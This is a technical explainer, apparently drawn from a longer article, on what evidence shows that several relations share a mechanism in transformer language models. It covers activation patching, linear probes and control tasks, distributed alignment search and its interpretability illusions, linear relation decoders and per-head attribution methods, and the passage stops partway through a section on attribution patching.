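# What it takes to show that several relations share a mechanism in a transformer

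## What it means for relations to share a mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour, and they often study how language models handle relations. A relation is a link between two items, such as the link between France and Paris ("capital of") or between hot and cold ("opposite of"). Language models rely on many relations to continue ordinary text. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) represents each instance as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). A model might use a separate computation for each relation, or it might use the same computation for several, in which case researchers say those relations share a mechanism. The difference matters in practice because an engineer who edits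 the part of a model that supplies capital cities will want to know what else depends on it.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream.

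Two kinds of component add to it. An attention head gathers information from some of the earlier positions and adds the result to the current one. An MLP block transforms the vector at one position without using any other. In the prompt "The capital of France is", the model has to produce its answer at the word "is", so some attention head must carry information there from the word "France".

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix (the unembedding matrix, W_U). The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Because each component only adds to the stream, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, can write the whole prediction as a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

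logits = (token's initial vector + all head outputs + all MLP outputs) × W_U

Because an answer is the sum of the components' contributions, a researcher can attribute part of it to each component. Quite different contributions can also have the same sum.

### Patching and probing

Activation patching swaps an internal vector, or activation, between two runs of the model and measures how the output changes. For example, the two runs could use the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", which differ in one word.

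1. Run the model on the France prompt and store the activation at one chosen place, say the output of one MLP block at the word "France".
2. Run the model on the Italy prompt and note by how much the logit of "Rome" exceeds the logit of "Paris".
3. Run the Italy prompt again, overwrite the activation at the matching place with the stored one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the gap between "Rome" and "Paris" with the gap from step 2.

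If the gap shrinks or reverses, the chosen place carries something that tells the two countries apart. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues:

effect = diff( f(x), f(x | do(c = h)) )

Here x is the Italy prompt, f(x) the model's output, c the chosen component, h the stored activation, and diff a measure of change such as the difference in logits. Instead of h, a researcher can insert a vector of zeros or an average over many prompts, which removes the component's particular contribution and is usually called ablation.

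The token position at which a patch works depends on the layer. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports patching experiments on sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", in which patching works at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late ones. The effective position probably shifts the same way in the capital prompts, from "France" to "is".

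Linear probing reads a model's activations without changing them. The researcher collects activations from one layer and position over many prompts, labels each one "France" or "Italy", and fits a vector w and a number b so that w·h + b is positive for France and negative for Italy. The researcher then tests the probe on prompts not used for fitting. High accuracy shows that a linear function can recover the country from the activation, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

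Researchers usually argue that several relations share a mechanism by showing, for example, either that patches at the same layer change the answers to questions about both capitals and languages, or that a probe fitted on capital prompts can also decode the country from language prompts. Both methods have limits, but part of the problem is that "shared" can refer to claims of very different strength.

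### Four meanings of sharing

The table lists four such claims, from weakest to strongest, for the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The language of France is". The right-hand column describes what each would look like, using hypothetical results.

| Claim | What the relations have in common | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Same location | Interventions on one layer or component change both answers | Ablating one MLP block costs the model both "Paris" and "French" |
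| Same representation | The same directions at that place encode the same information | One vector stands for France in both prompts |
| Same route | The same heads read the same positions and feed the same later components | One head copies from "France" to "is" in both prompts, and the same later blocks use the copy |
| Same computation | A state formed for one relation does its work in the other | The state for France from the capital prompt, placed in "The language of Italy is", turns the answer into "French" |

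To support the strongest claim, the experiment in the last row must produce "French", which would show that the patched state had entered the language computation and played its normal part there. An answer of "Paris" would mean that the patch had carried over a finished answer.

Relations can share a location without sharing a mechanism. The last layer's vector at the final position determines the logits of every prompt, so patching it will change the answer to any question. Sharing a smaller component can be just as uninformative. According to *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), an attention head that several tasks reuse often produces a different output for each.

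A shared representation can likewise feed into different processing. In *Shared relations, specific choices*, Shu (2026) gave three small models prompts stating that Lina is red and Niko is blue, then asked about one of the two. Shu found a direction in the middle layers that encodes how the two colours combine. A single direction fitted on one set of names captured 80% to 89% of this relational component's squared length for other names. But in one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the same vector at the same strength pushed the choice of answer one way in prompts with orange and purple as answers and the opposite way in prompts of a different form with red and blue. Shu attributes the reversal to how later components process the vector, but the evidence for this is partly indirect, because the experiments that separated the downstream paths by holding late components fixed used another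 set of prompts. The reversal is still enough to show that the same representation can have different effects in different prompts.

The nearest measured case of a shared route without a shared computation comes from Quirke (2026), *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. Quirke studied attention heads that matter for adding and subtracting clock times in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After the leading head was ablated, restoring its normal activation at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage. If the head held the operation, moving its state from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt should make the model add. The move raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a state from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the effect was not specific to addition. Quirke concludes that the head passes on broad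 context from the prompt. The experiment fixed the head and the positions but did not follow every later component, so it does not quite establish a complete route. Two operations could plausibly depend on one head that signals that the prompt is about clock times, while the arithmetic happens elsewhere.

Resemblance alone is a weaker claim than any of the four. Two tasks can be organized in the same way without sharing components. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports a stable division of labour across six instruction-following tasks, in which attention heads mostly gather and route information and MLP neurons mostly store it and carry out the result. However, the tasks did not reuse one universal set of heads and neurons.

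### Four rival explanations

Evidence that seems to support one of these claims can have other causes, and a convincing case has to exclude them.

Some components serve every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified circuits, the sets of components that contribute most to a behaviour, for six tasks that included addition and school science questions. For each task, they compared the accuracy lost by ablating its own circuit with the accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits. With one standard method of finding circuits, the average difference was only 0.7 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of those were MLP blocks. This overlap isn't enough to infer that addition and science questions run on the same algorithm. But Li and Subramani allow that models may develop reusable operations that serve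 many behaviours, so the overlap isn't evidence against a shared mechanism either, since it would appear whether or not the tasks shared one.

Relations may also look alike because their answers are of the same type. "Paris is the capital of" and "Sushi is a dish from" are both completed with the name of a country. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) examines linear decoders, each of which is a formula W·s + b that turns a subject's vector s into a vector for its answer under one relation. Christ and colleagues applied each relation's decoder to the subjects of every other relation. Several decoders gave the right answer more than 70% of the time on a relation they had not been built for. Christ and colleagues concluded from the pattern of successes that the decoders pick out coarse properties such as "country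 of X", which covers both capital cities and foods. Some of the overlap had even less to do with meaning. A decoder for the first letter of a word worked on superlatives, probably because words like "biggest" tend to begin with the same token as the plain adjective.

Patching can help separate the type of an answer from the answer itself. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) describes moving late MLP outputs from prompts that pair names with foods into prompts that pair names with sports. If those outputs carry only the answer's type, food words in general should become more probable.

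Two relations may also share heads because their prompts share a template. "The capital of France is" and "The language of France is" differ in one word, so a head that responds to the frame "The … of … is" will appear in both, whatever the relation. Wording matters even within a single task. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations*, instruction prompts and example prompts for the same task shared on average 73% of the relevant heads, so about a quarter changed with the style of prompt. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports patches between different templates for the same task. Easy tasks recovered at particular layers, but reversing a word and flipping the sentiment of a text showed no recovery at any layer in five of six models. Since a task's own state may not survive a change of wording, results from a single template are weak evidence that two relations share a mechanism.

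Finally, relations can share a representation without sharing the components that produce it, because the residual stream is a sum and different heads and MLP blocks can produce nearly the same vector. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, raise this problem about earlier work on filler-gap constructions, sentences in which a word such as "who" fills a role left empty later on ("The man knows who the teacher liked"). According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), Boguraev and colleagues found evidence in 2025 that seven such constructions share one representation in the model Pythia-6.9B. That work examined vectors in the residual stream, so it could not determine which components had written them. Kumon and Yanaka therefore patched individual heads, mainly in the smaller Pythia 1B, and found that the same few heads in the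 middle layers stood out across the constructions. This is evidence against separate pathways, at least at the level of heads.

### Kinds of relation

Research on shared mechanisms deals with four main kinds of relation. The model learns factual relations, such as capital-of, during training and stores them in its weights. Lexical relations hold between words. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) covers synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (more general terms, as "animal" is to "dog") and hyponyms (more specific ones). Grammatical relations connect parts of a sentence, like "who" and "liked" above. Relations of the fourth kind, such as Lina's colour, are stated only in the prompt. Some of the more carefully controlled studies use tasks that fit these categories loosely or not at all, such as clock arithmetic.

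Results on one kind of relation may not carry over to another, because the information the model needs starts out in different places. The model has to retrieve a capital from its weights, but Lina's colour from another position in the prompt. Shu also found large differences in the internal states. In the middle layers, 49% to 82% of the variation Shu analysed in the colour prompts depended on the combination of the two attributes. For subject-verb number agreement, the figure stayed below 10% at every depth sampled.

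Even relations of the same kind may not share a mechanism. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations and, for 48% of them, found a linear decoder that recovered most of the answers. Linear decoders failed on others, such as the CEO of a company, although the model answered correctly. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) reports relatively clear geometric structure for hypernyms, hyponyms and part-whole relations and none for synonyms. In grammar, Kumon and Yanaka found no single mechanism for words like "any", which need a licensing word elsewhere in the sentence, such as "No" in "No student has liked any…", although the same model had one for filler-gap constructions.

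Relations seem to share mechanisms to different degrees. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied a kind of distraction in LLaMA-3.1-8B, in which the sentence "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" makes the model more likely to name Tokyo as the capital of China. For each of 19 relations, they searched for a set of heads whose removal counteracts this effect, then tested each set on the other relations. They scored each set by the share of the distractor's damage that it undid, compared with the average set on the same relation. The sets scored +0.512 on their own relation, +0.069 on others in the same semantic family and −0.054 on the rest. Zheng and Shi read each set as a mixture of heads that work for all relations, heads that work for a family and heads specific to one relation, plus some that reflect the template or the search procedure. These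 heads affect how the model responds to a distractor and may have little to do with how it looks up a capital, but any search for components on a single relation could return the same kind of mixture.

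## What probes and patching leave undecided

A linear probe can pick up information that the model never uses, and some of its accuracy may come from what the probe learned in its own training. Both problems arise even with a single relation, before anyone tests the probe on a second one.

### What a probe's accuracy measures

Suppose a probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on from a model's activations. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, the probe could score well just by memorising that "walk" is a verb, without using anything the model has worked out about the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. The researcher gives every distinct word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe on the relabelled text.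 The model can't have encoded random labels, so the probe can learn them only by memorising. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A hypothetical probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points. One that scores 93% and 60% has a selectivity of 33 points and is much better evidence about the model, despite its lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for part-of-speech tagging were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

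The comparison depends on how well the control task is designed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels produce a task unlike language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. If a word is missing from the control task's training data, the best strategy is to guess the most frequent label. Part of the gap between the probe's scores on the real and control tasks may therefore come from these differences between the control task and language.

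A control can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when patched. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control. The average difference in AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

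A probe meant to detect a relation may instead detect the type of answer. For example, a probe trained to tell prompts like "The capital of France is" from prompts like "The opposite of hot is" might group "The largest city of Brazil is" with the capitals. This could be because the model represents the two relations in the same way, or because the probe only detects that the next word will be a city. Prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" would help to separate these explanations, because they have cities as answers but ask about neither capitals nor largest cities. If the probe groups these with the capitals too, it is probably detecting the answer type.

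### Removing what the probe found

Control tasks don't show whether the model uses the information. Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, addressed this by removing a property from the model's representation and measuring how its behaviour changed. With a linear probe whose direction w has length 1, a researcher can subtract the part of the activation h that lies along w:

h_new = h − (w·h) w

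The researcher can then train a fresh probe on the altered activations and repeat the step until no linear probe recovers the property. If the model's predictions hardly change, the model wasn't relying on the property in that form. Elazar and colleagues applied amnesic probing to the language model BERT for properties such as part of speech, and found that high probe accuracy did not mean BERT used the property to predict words.

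The same test can cover two relations. If removing the direction that separates France from Italy damages answers about both capitals and languages, both probably depend on it. The researcher would still need to remove other directions that contribute about as much to the activation, since any large enough change might harm both answers. Even if those removals did less damage, the test wouldn't show how the model uses the direction. One set of heads might use it to find the capital and another to find the language.

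### Linear relation decoders

The linear decoders that Hernandez and colleagues built in 2023 go further than an ordinary probe, because they produce a vector for the whole answer and not just a label. The method starts from F(s), the computation that turns a subject's vector s at some middle layer into the model's final vector. Near one example s₀, a first-order approximation gives

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = J·s + [F(s₀) − J·s₀]

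J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. The approximation has the form W·s + b, with J as W and the expression in square brackets as b. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight examples of a relation. They found that the result underestimated the size of changes in the output, so they multiplied W by a constant β, which was 2.25 in the model GPT-J:

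decoder(s) = βW·s + b

They took W and b from the model's own derivatives and didn't train a new classifier, so the worry about memorising carries less weight here. They also tested whether the model responds to what the decoder reads. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". To change this to "guitar", Hernandez and colleagues ran the decoder backwards and added the resulting change to the vector for Miles Davis:

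Δs = W⁻¹(o_guitar − o_trumpet)

In practice they used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W. For the relations they examined in detail, the edit worked about as well as inserting the vector of someone who does play the guitar. Across relations, the decoder's accuracy correlated with the success of these edits at 0.84, though the correlation was weaker when they chose the layer for the best accuracy instead of the best edits. When a relation passes both tests, that is good evidence that the model uses information close to what the decoder reads. No linear method exceeded 6% on company CEOs, the failure mentioned earlier.

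Accurate decoders for two relations may still work in different ways. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) tried using only the matrix, without b and β. This matched 90% of GPT-J's predictions on 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, but only 40% on other relations, where the full formula reached 61%. In Llama-7b, across four languages, the matrix alone scored 19% on the colours of things, compared with 70% for the full formula. Decoding colour seems to depend much more on the added vector b than decoding word forms does. Xia and Kalita didn't test whether edits based on their decoders change the model's answers.

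### Applying one relation's decoder to another

To follow up the overlaps described earlier, Christ and colleagues repeated their cross-test on 79 relations, many of them chosen to share a property. Three of these concerned the gender associated with a personal characteristic, a university degree or an occupation. A decoder for any one of the three scored about 65% on the others, and the occupation decoder did better on characteristics than the characteristics decoder did. Decoders for the inside and outside colours of fruit were also interchangeable, though each scored only about 30%. Scores fell to zero between groups with no property in common. The same grouping appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

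These results fit the view that the decoders extract coarse properties, here gender or colour, rather than distinct relations. But some of the scores are less impressive than they look, because gender questions often have only two possible answers, and always giving the more common one is right at least half the time.

Unlike Hernandez and colleagues, Christ and colleagues trained their decoders on the correct answers, so the decoders may have learned part of the task themselves. Results on new subjects suggest that they did. Christ and colleagues also built a compact version, in which a small set of shared arrays (a tensor network) generates the matrix for every relation. On subjects left out of training, these generated decoders averaged 42% across the 79 relations, compared with 30% for always guessing a relation's most common answer.

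Storing separate matrices for the original 47 relations took about 788 million numbers, while shared arrays with fewer than one million were more accurate than low-rank matrices trained separately for each relation. This doesn't by itself show that the relations share a mechanism, because the arrays compress decoders that researchers trained, and the model's own computation needn't be organised in the same way. When Christ and colleagues used the arrays to generate a decoder for a new relation, it was useful only if the relation was nearly interchangeable with one from training. Arithmetic was an exception. For operations such as "plus 6", generated decoders averaged 96% on operations left out of training, so some families of relations do have a regular structure that a linear method can find.

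Decoders can also make relations look more separate than they are. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. After training, each subject's vector was approximately a sum of the vectors for all its answers. Reading out each relation took a different linear map, but one MLP block selected the answer for all of them. The block had learned a general way to pick out the requested answer. When the researchers gave the subjects new vectors encoding a fresh set of random facts, the model answered many questions about the new facts without further training.

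In another version of the model, the subject vectors stayed random throughout training. With large enough vectors, this version still learned every fact, but linear maps from the subject vectors performed no better than chance. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence against a shared mechanism, because the model may store the facts in its weights, where a probe on the subject's vector can't find them.

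It is much less clear whether ordinary language models contain a general selector like this one. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear probes to five pretrained models and found that subjects' vectors encode answers linearly. On a set of facts drawn from Wikipedia, tested on three models, the probes ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for a constant guess. But the researchers acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. The experiments that identified the selector all used the small synthetic models.

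### Equal recovery through different heads

Patching changes the model's computation directly, so a successful patch shows that the patched activation can affect the answer, but not how the information got into that activation. The following example uses invented numbers.

A researcher patches the residual stream at the word "is", after layer 15, from a France prompt into an Italy prompt. The researcher does this once with "The capital of … is" and once with "The language of … is". In each case the gap is the logit of the French answer minus the logit of the Italian one, and

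recovery = (gap after patch − gap for Italy) / (gap for France − gap for Italy)

For capitals, the gap is +4.0 on the France prompt, −4.0 on the Italy prompt and +3.2 after the patch, so recovery is 7.2/8.0, or 90%. For languages, the three values are +3.0, −3.0 and +2.4, so recovery is 5.4/6.0, which is also 90%. The two relations look identical at this layer. The researcher then patches the outputs of four earlier heads, one at a time. For simplicity, suppose their effects are additive.

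| Patched activation (invented results) | Recovery, capital | Recovery, language |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer 15 | 90% | 90% |
| Head A | 50% | 0% |
| Head B | 40% | 0% |
| Head C | 0% | 60% |
| Head D | 0% | 30% |

The relations have no heads in common. The first patch couldn't reveal this because it replaces the whole sum in the residual stream, whichever heads contributed to it. Patching the residual stream at every layer might not reveal it either, because if heads A and C are in one layer and B and D in another, the two relations could have very similar recovery curves.

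### Searching for a direction to swap

Patching the whole residual stream transfers everything that differs between the two prompts, along with the variable of interest. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, restricts the patch to one or a few directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates. DAS rotates the activation so that one coordinate, or a small group, represents the variable of interest, swaps only those coordinates between two runs, then rotates back.

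With a single direction, the swap is

b_new = b + ((s − b)·a) a

where b is the activation in the run that the researcher changes, s is the activation in the run that supplies the new value, and a is a direction of length 1. If b = (2, 1), s = (5, 4) and a = (1, 0), the result is (5, 1). The first number comes from s and the second stays as it was. The researcher leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts a by gradient descent until the swap produces the desired output as often as possible.

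Because DAS searches for a direction that works, finding one isn't strong evidence by itself. It can also be unclear what the direction represents. Geiger and colleagues found a perfect match for lexical entailment, the relation that holds between "dog" and "animal" because every dog is an animal. They could break the representation they found down into representations of the individual words, though a representation of whether two items were equal did not break down this way. A successful swap may therefore involve a representation of the relation itself, or only of the items it connects.

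DAS becomes more informative when a researcher learns the direction on one task and tests it on another. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, did this with the sentences described earlier in which a word fills a role left empty later. "I know who the man liked" can end there, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". The researchers learned directions that switch the model between these expectations, then applied them to other constructions, such as "It was the boy that the man liked". Their main results come from the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, and two larger versions behaved similarly.

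The study used two controls to test rival explanations. One was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no gap. The other used verbs that either need an object or don't, so the model chose between the same two continuations, a full stop and "him". If the learned direction merely made a full stop more likely, it should have worked on this control too. In single-clause sentences, the effect on constructions left out of training was significantly larger than on either control at every position tested. This result makes it unlikely that the direction simply favours one answer, and is much better evidence of a shared representation than a probe that works on two relations.

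The sharing was a matter of degree. Directions learned from sentences about people ("who") had weaker effects in sentences about things ("what"), even within the same construction. Directions learned from one-clause sentences worked at the start of two-clause sentences, lost much of their effect at the first verb, and regained it towards the second verb.

Boguraev and colleagues also found that rarer constructions tended to benefit more from directions learned from other constructions. They suggest that models process rare constructions with mechanisms developed for common, similar ones. This is plausible, but it rests on only seven constructions, and some don't fit the trend. Restrictive relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked") were the most common and transferred poorly to the others. Topicalization ("Actually, the boy the man liked") was rare and benefited little. Boguraev and colleagues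 attribute both exceptions to how little these constructions resemble the rest, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

All of these swaps were in the residual stream, so they couldn't show which heads wrote the shared direction. Kumon and Yanaka addressed that question in their work on individual heads.

### Directions the model does not normally use

A swap can also succeed through a pathway that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

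y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so the network returns x. The third unit does all the work. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

Now suppose a researcher swaps the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units, from a run with input 3 into a run with input 1. The hidden units are (3, 0, 3) in the run with input 3 and (1, 0, 1) in the run with input 1. The swap changes (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2·1 + 1 = 3. Swapping the third unit would have produced the same output, but here the third unit hasn't changed. The output changed because the patch used variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

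Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name to avoid, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the signal inside that MLP block, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then measured what percentage of the logit gap between the right and wrong names each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

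| Patched activation | Share of the gap removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the entire MLP block slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it removed almost half the gap. Most of that effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues took out the part of the direction that can't influence later layers. In each MLP block of GPT-2 Small, a matrix converts 3,072 internal values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything downstream.

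The problem affects factual relations too. Makelov and colleagues found similar directions in factual recall and showed that patching along one is roughly equivalent to making a simple edit to the model's weights. This could explain why researchers can sometimes change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. It could also make relations appear to share a mechanism when they don't. If patching along one direction in an MLP block changes answers about both capitals and languages, the patch may have activated the same dormant pathway in both cases, even though the model normally uses it for neither.

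Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive, desirable explanations can meet it. They also attribute the cases Makelov and colleagues found to how that team trained and evaluated the directions.

The argument about definitions has some force. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that in the three-unit network, the line between genuine and illusory directions depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the hidden units makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal. One could also describe the MLP block as containing two representations of the signal whose effects normally cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find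 it implausible that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

The dispute matters less in practice because, whatever one calls the effect, a direction is poor evidence that the block normally carries the signal if patching it removes 46.7% of the gap and patching the whole block removes none. Researchers can make this comparison whenever they use DAS on an MLP block, and can also test the direction without its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, which is somewhat reassuring about the results on filler-gap sentences.

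### Which meanings of sharing these methods can support

Patching supports **same location** more directly than it supports the other three meanings of sharing. In the invented example, the residual stream after layer 15 matters for both relations, but it matters for every other prompt too, so the shared location is little evidence that they share a mechanism.

These methods can also support **same representation** when combined well. A probe that works on both relations is some evidence, but it is stronger evidence if a direction learned on one relation changes answers to the other and has little effect on controls with the same possible answers. Boguraev and colleagues come close to this standard. Christ and colleagues' cross-tests of linear decoders fall further short, because they did not intervene on the model and many of the successes correlate with the type of answer.

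Probing or patching at a layer can't show that several relations use the **same route**, because neither method identifies which heads wrote the information or which later components used it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) has the same limitation when the researcher swaps directions in the residual stream.

Probes and patching also can't establish the claim of **same computation**. A direction that works in two relations might feed two different computations, as the colour direction in Shu's study seems to. Supporting this claim would require the kind of transfer experiment described earlier, with a matched control state.

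## Measuring which attention heads carry each relation

In the invented example, patching individual heads showed that capitals and languages used different ones. A real model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and researchers have three main ways to score them: project a head's output onto the answer, patch the head and measure the change, or estimate the patch's effect from gradients. The scores of all heads on one relation make up that relation's head profile, and two relations with similar profiles seem to depend on the same heads. How strongly similar profiles support that conclusion depends on what the scores measure.

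### Direct logit attribution

Since the logits are a sum of contributions, a researcher can pass one head's output through the unembedding matrix on its own. This method, direct logit attribution, treats layer normalisation as division by a fixed number. For a head with output a_h at the final position,

direct contribution to "Paris" = (a_h / scale) · W_U["Paris"]

where W_U["Paris"] is the column of the matrix that produces the logit of "Paris". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, extended the method by splitting each head's output according to where the information came from. The output is a weighted sum over token positions:

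a_h = Σₖ Aₖ · vₖ · W_O

Aₖ is the share of the head's attention that goes to position k, vₖ is the vector the head reads there, and W_O is a matrix that converts this vector into a form the head can add to the residual stream. Each term of the sum has its own direct contribution.

For example, Chughtai and colleagues gave the model Pythia-2.8B the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Head 22.15 (layer 22, head 15) added 1.427 to the logit of "basketball". Of this, 0.397 came from the name and 1.026 from the words "plays the sport of". Those words alone added slightly more to "games" (1.082), but with the name included, "basketball" received the larger total.

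Direct logit attribution can't detect indirect effects. An early head may write a signal that a later head uses without directly making any answer more likely, and its score will then be close to zero. The score also depends on which answers the researcher compares. If a head adds 2 to the logit of every large city, it contributes 2 to the logit of "Paris" but nothing to the difference between "Paris" and "Rome". A researcher who looks only at "Paris" could therefore conclude that relations share a mechanism when they only share a type of answer.

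Splitting by position can mislead too, because earlier layers may already have moved information between positions. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, head 26.6 favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's words. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped those words from attending to the name, the head no longer favoured the right sport. Some other head must have first copied information about the player to the relation's words.

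### Subject, relation and mixed heads

Chughtai and colleagues used the split to classify heads, mainly in Pythia-2.8B, on 106 prompts covering ten factual relations. They called a head a subject head if its average contribution to the right answer was more than ten times larger from the subject's tokens than from the relation's, and a relation head if it was more than ten times larger from the relation's tokens. They called the rest, including head 22.15, mixed heads. Of the ten heads that contributed most on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads.

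Subject heads retrieve facts about the subject whether or not they answer the prompt. One promoted "basketball" even when the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Another, head 17.2, produced several facts about a place, such as its country, cities and currency. A head like this could help with several relations without distinguishing between them.

Relation heads promote many possible answers of the right type and largely ignore the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes, performance didn't fall on average. Some of these heads served more than one relation. Head 13.31, for example, was important for both sports and countries. It could perform one general operation, such as reading a category word and promoting members of that category, or it could have learned two unrelated associations,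 and we can't tell which from its score.

These results come from a small, handmade set of prompts and mostly from one older model, although Chughtai and colleagues also found all three classes in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They describe the boundaries between the classes as somewhat arbitrary.

### Patching one head at a time

Patching a single head captures its indirect effects, because later layers recompute their outputs from the changed residual stream. It requires one extra run per head for each prompt pair, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads needs 1,024 runs per pair. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs by removing random groups of heads and using regression to estimate how much each head contributes to the drop in performance. This method needed up to 50 times fewer evaluations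 than removing heads individually, with similar accuracy. It assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up.

That assumption can fail when later heads compensate for a missing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that head A adds 3 to the logit of the right answer and a later head B adds 0.5. After the researcher removes A, B's contribution rises to 2.5. The total falls from 3.5 to 2.5, so A appears to contribute only 1. If B compensates on capital prompts but not on language prompts, A will look much more important for the language prompts, even if both relations normally depend on it equally. A low patching score therefore doesn't show that a head was inactive.

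Researchers had already found such compensation in factual recall and called it the hydra effect. To avoid it, Chughtai and colleagues removed only the direct path from each group of heads to the logits. Later components still received the heads' original outputs, so they had nothing to compensate for. The table shows the resulting increase in the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, for four of the relations.

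| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| has the capital city of | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

The model used all four sources for every relation, but in very different proportions. Relation heads mattered most for countries and hardly at all for macronutrients. Chughtai and colleagues classified the heads separately for each relation, so a column may refer to different heads in different rows. The table therefore shows more clearly that the relations use the same types of source than that they use the same individual components.

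### Estimating patches from gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch at once. A gradient shows how quickly the loss L changes as an activation changes, so multiplying it by the size of the planned change gives an approximate effect:

effect on L ≈ (z′ − z) · ∇_z L

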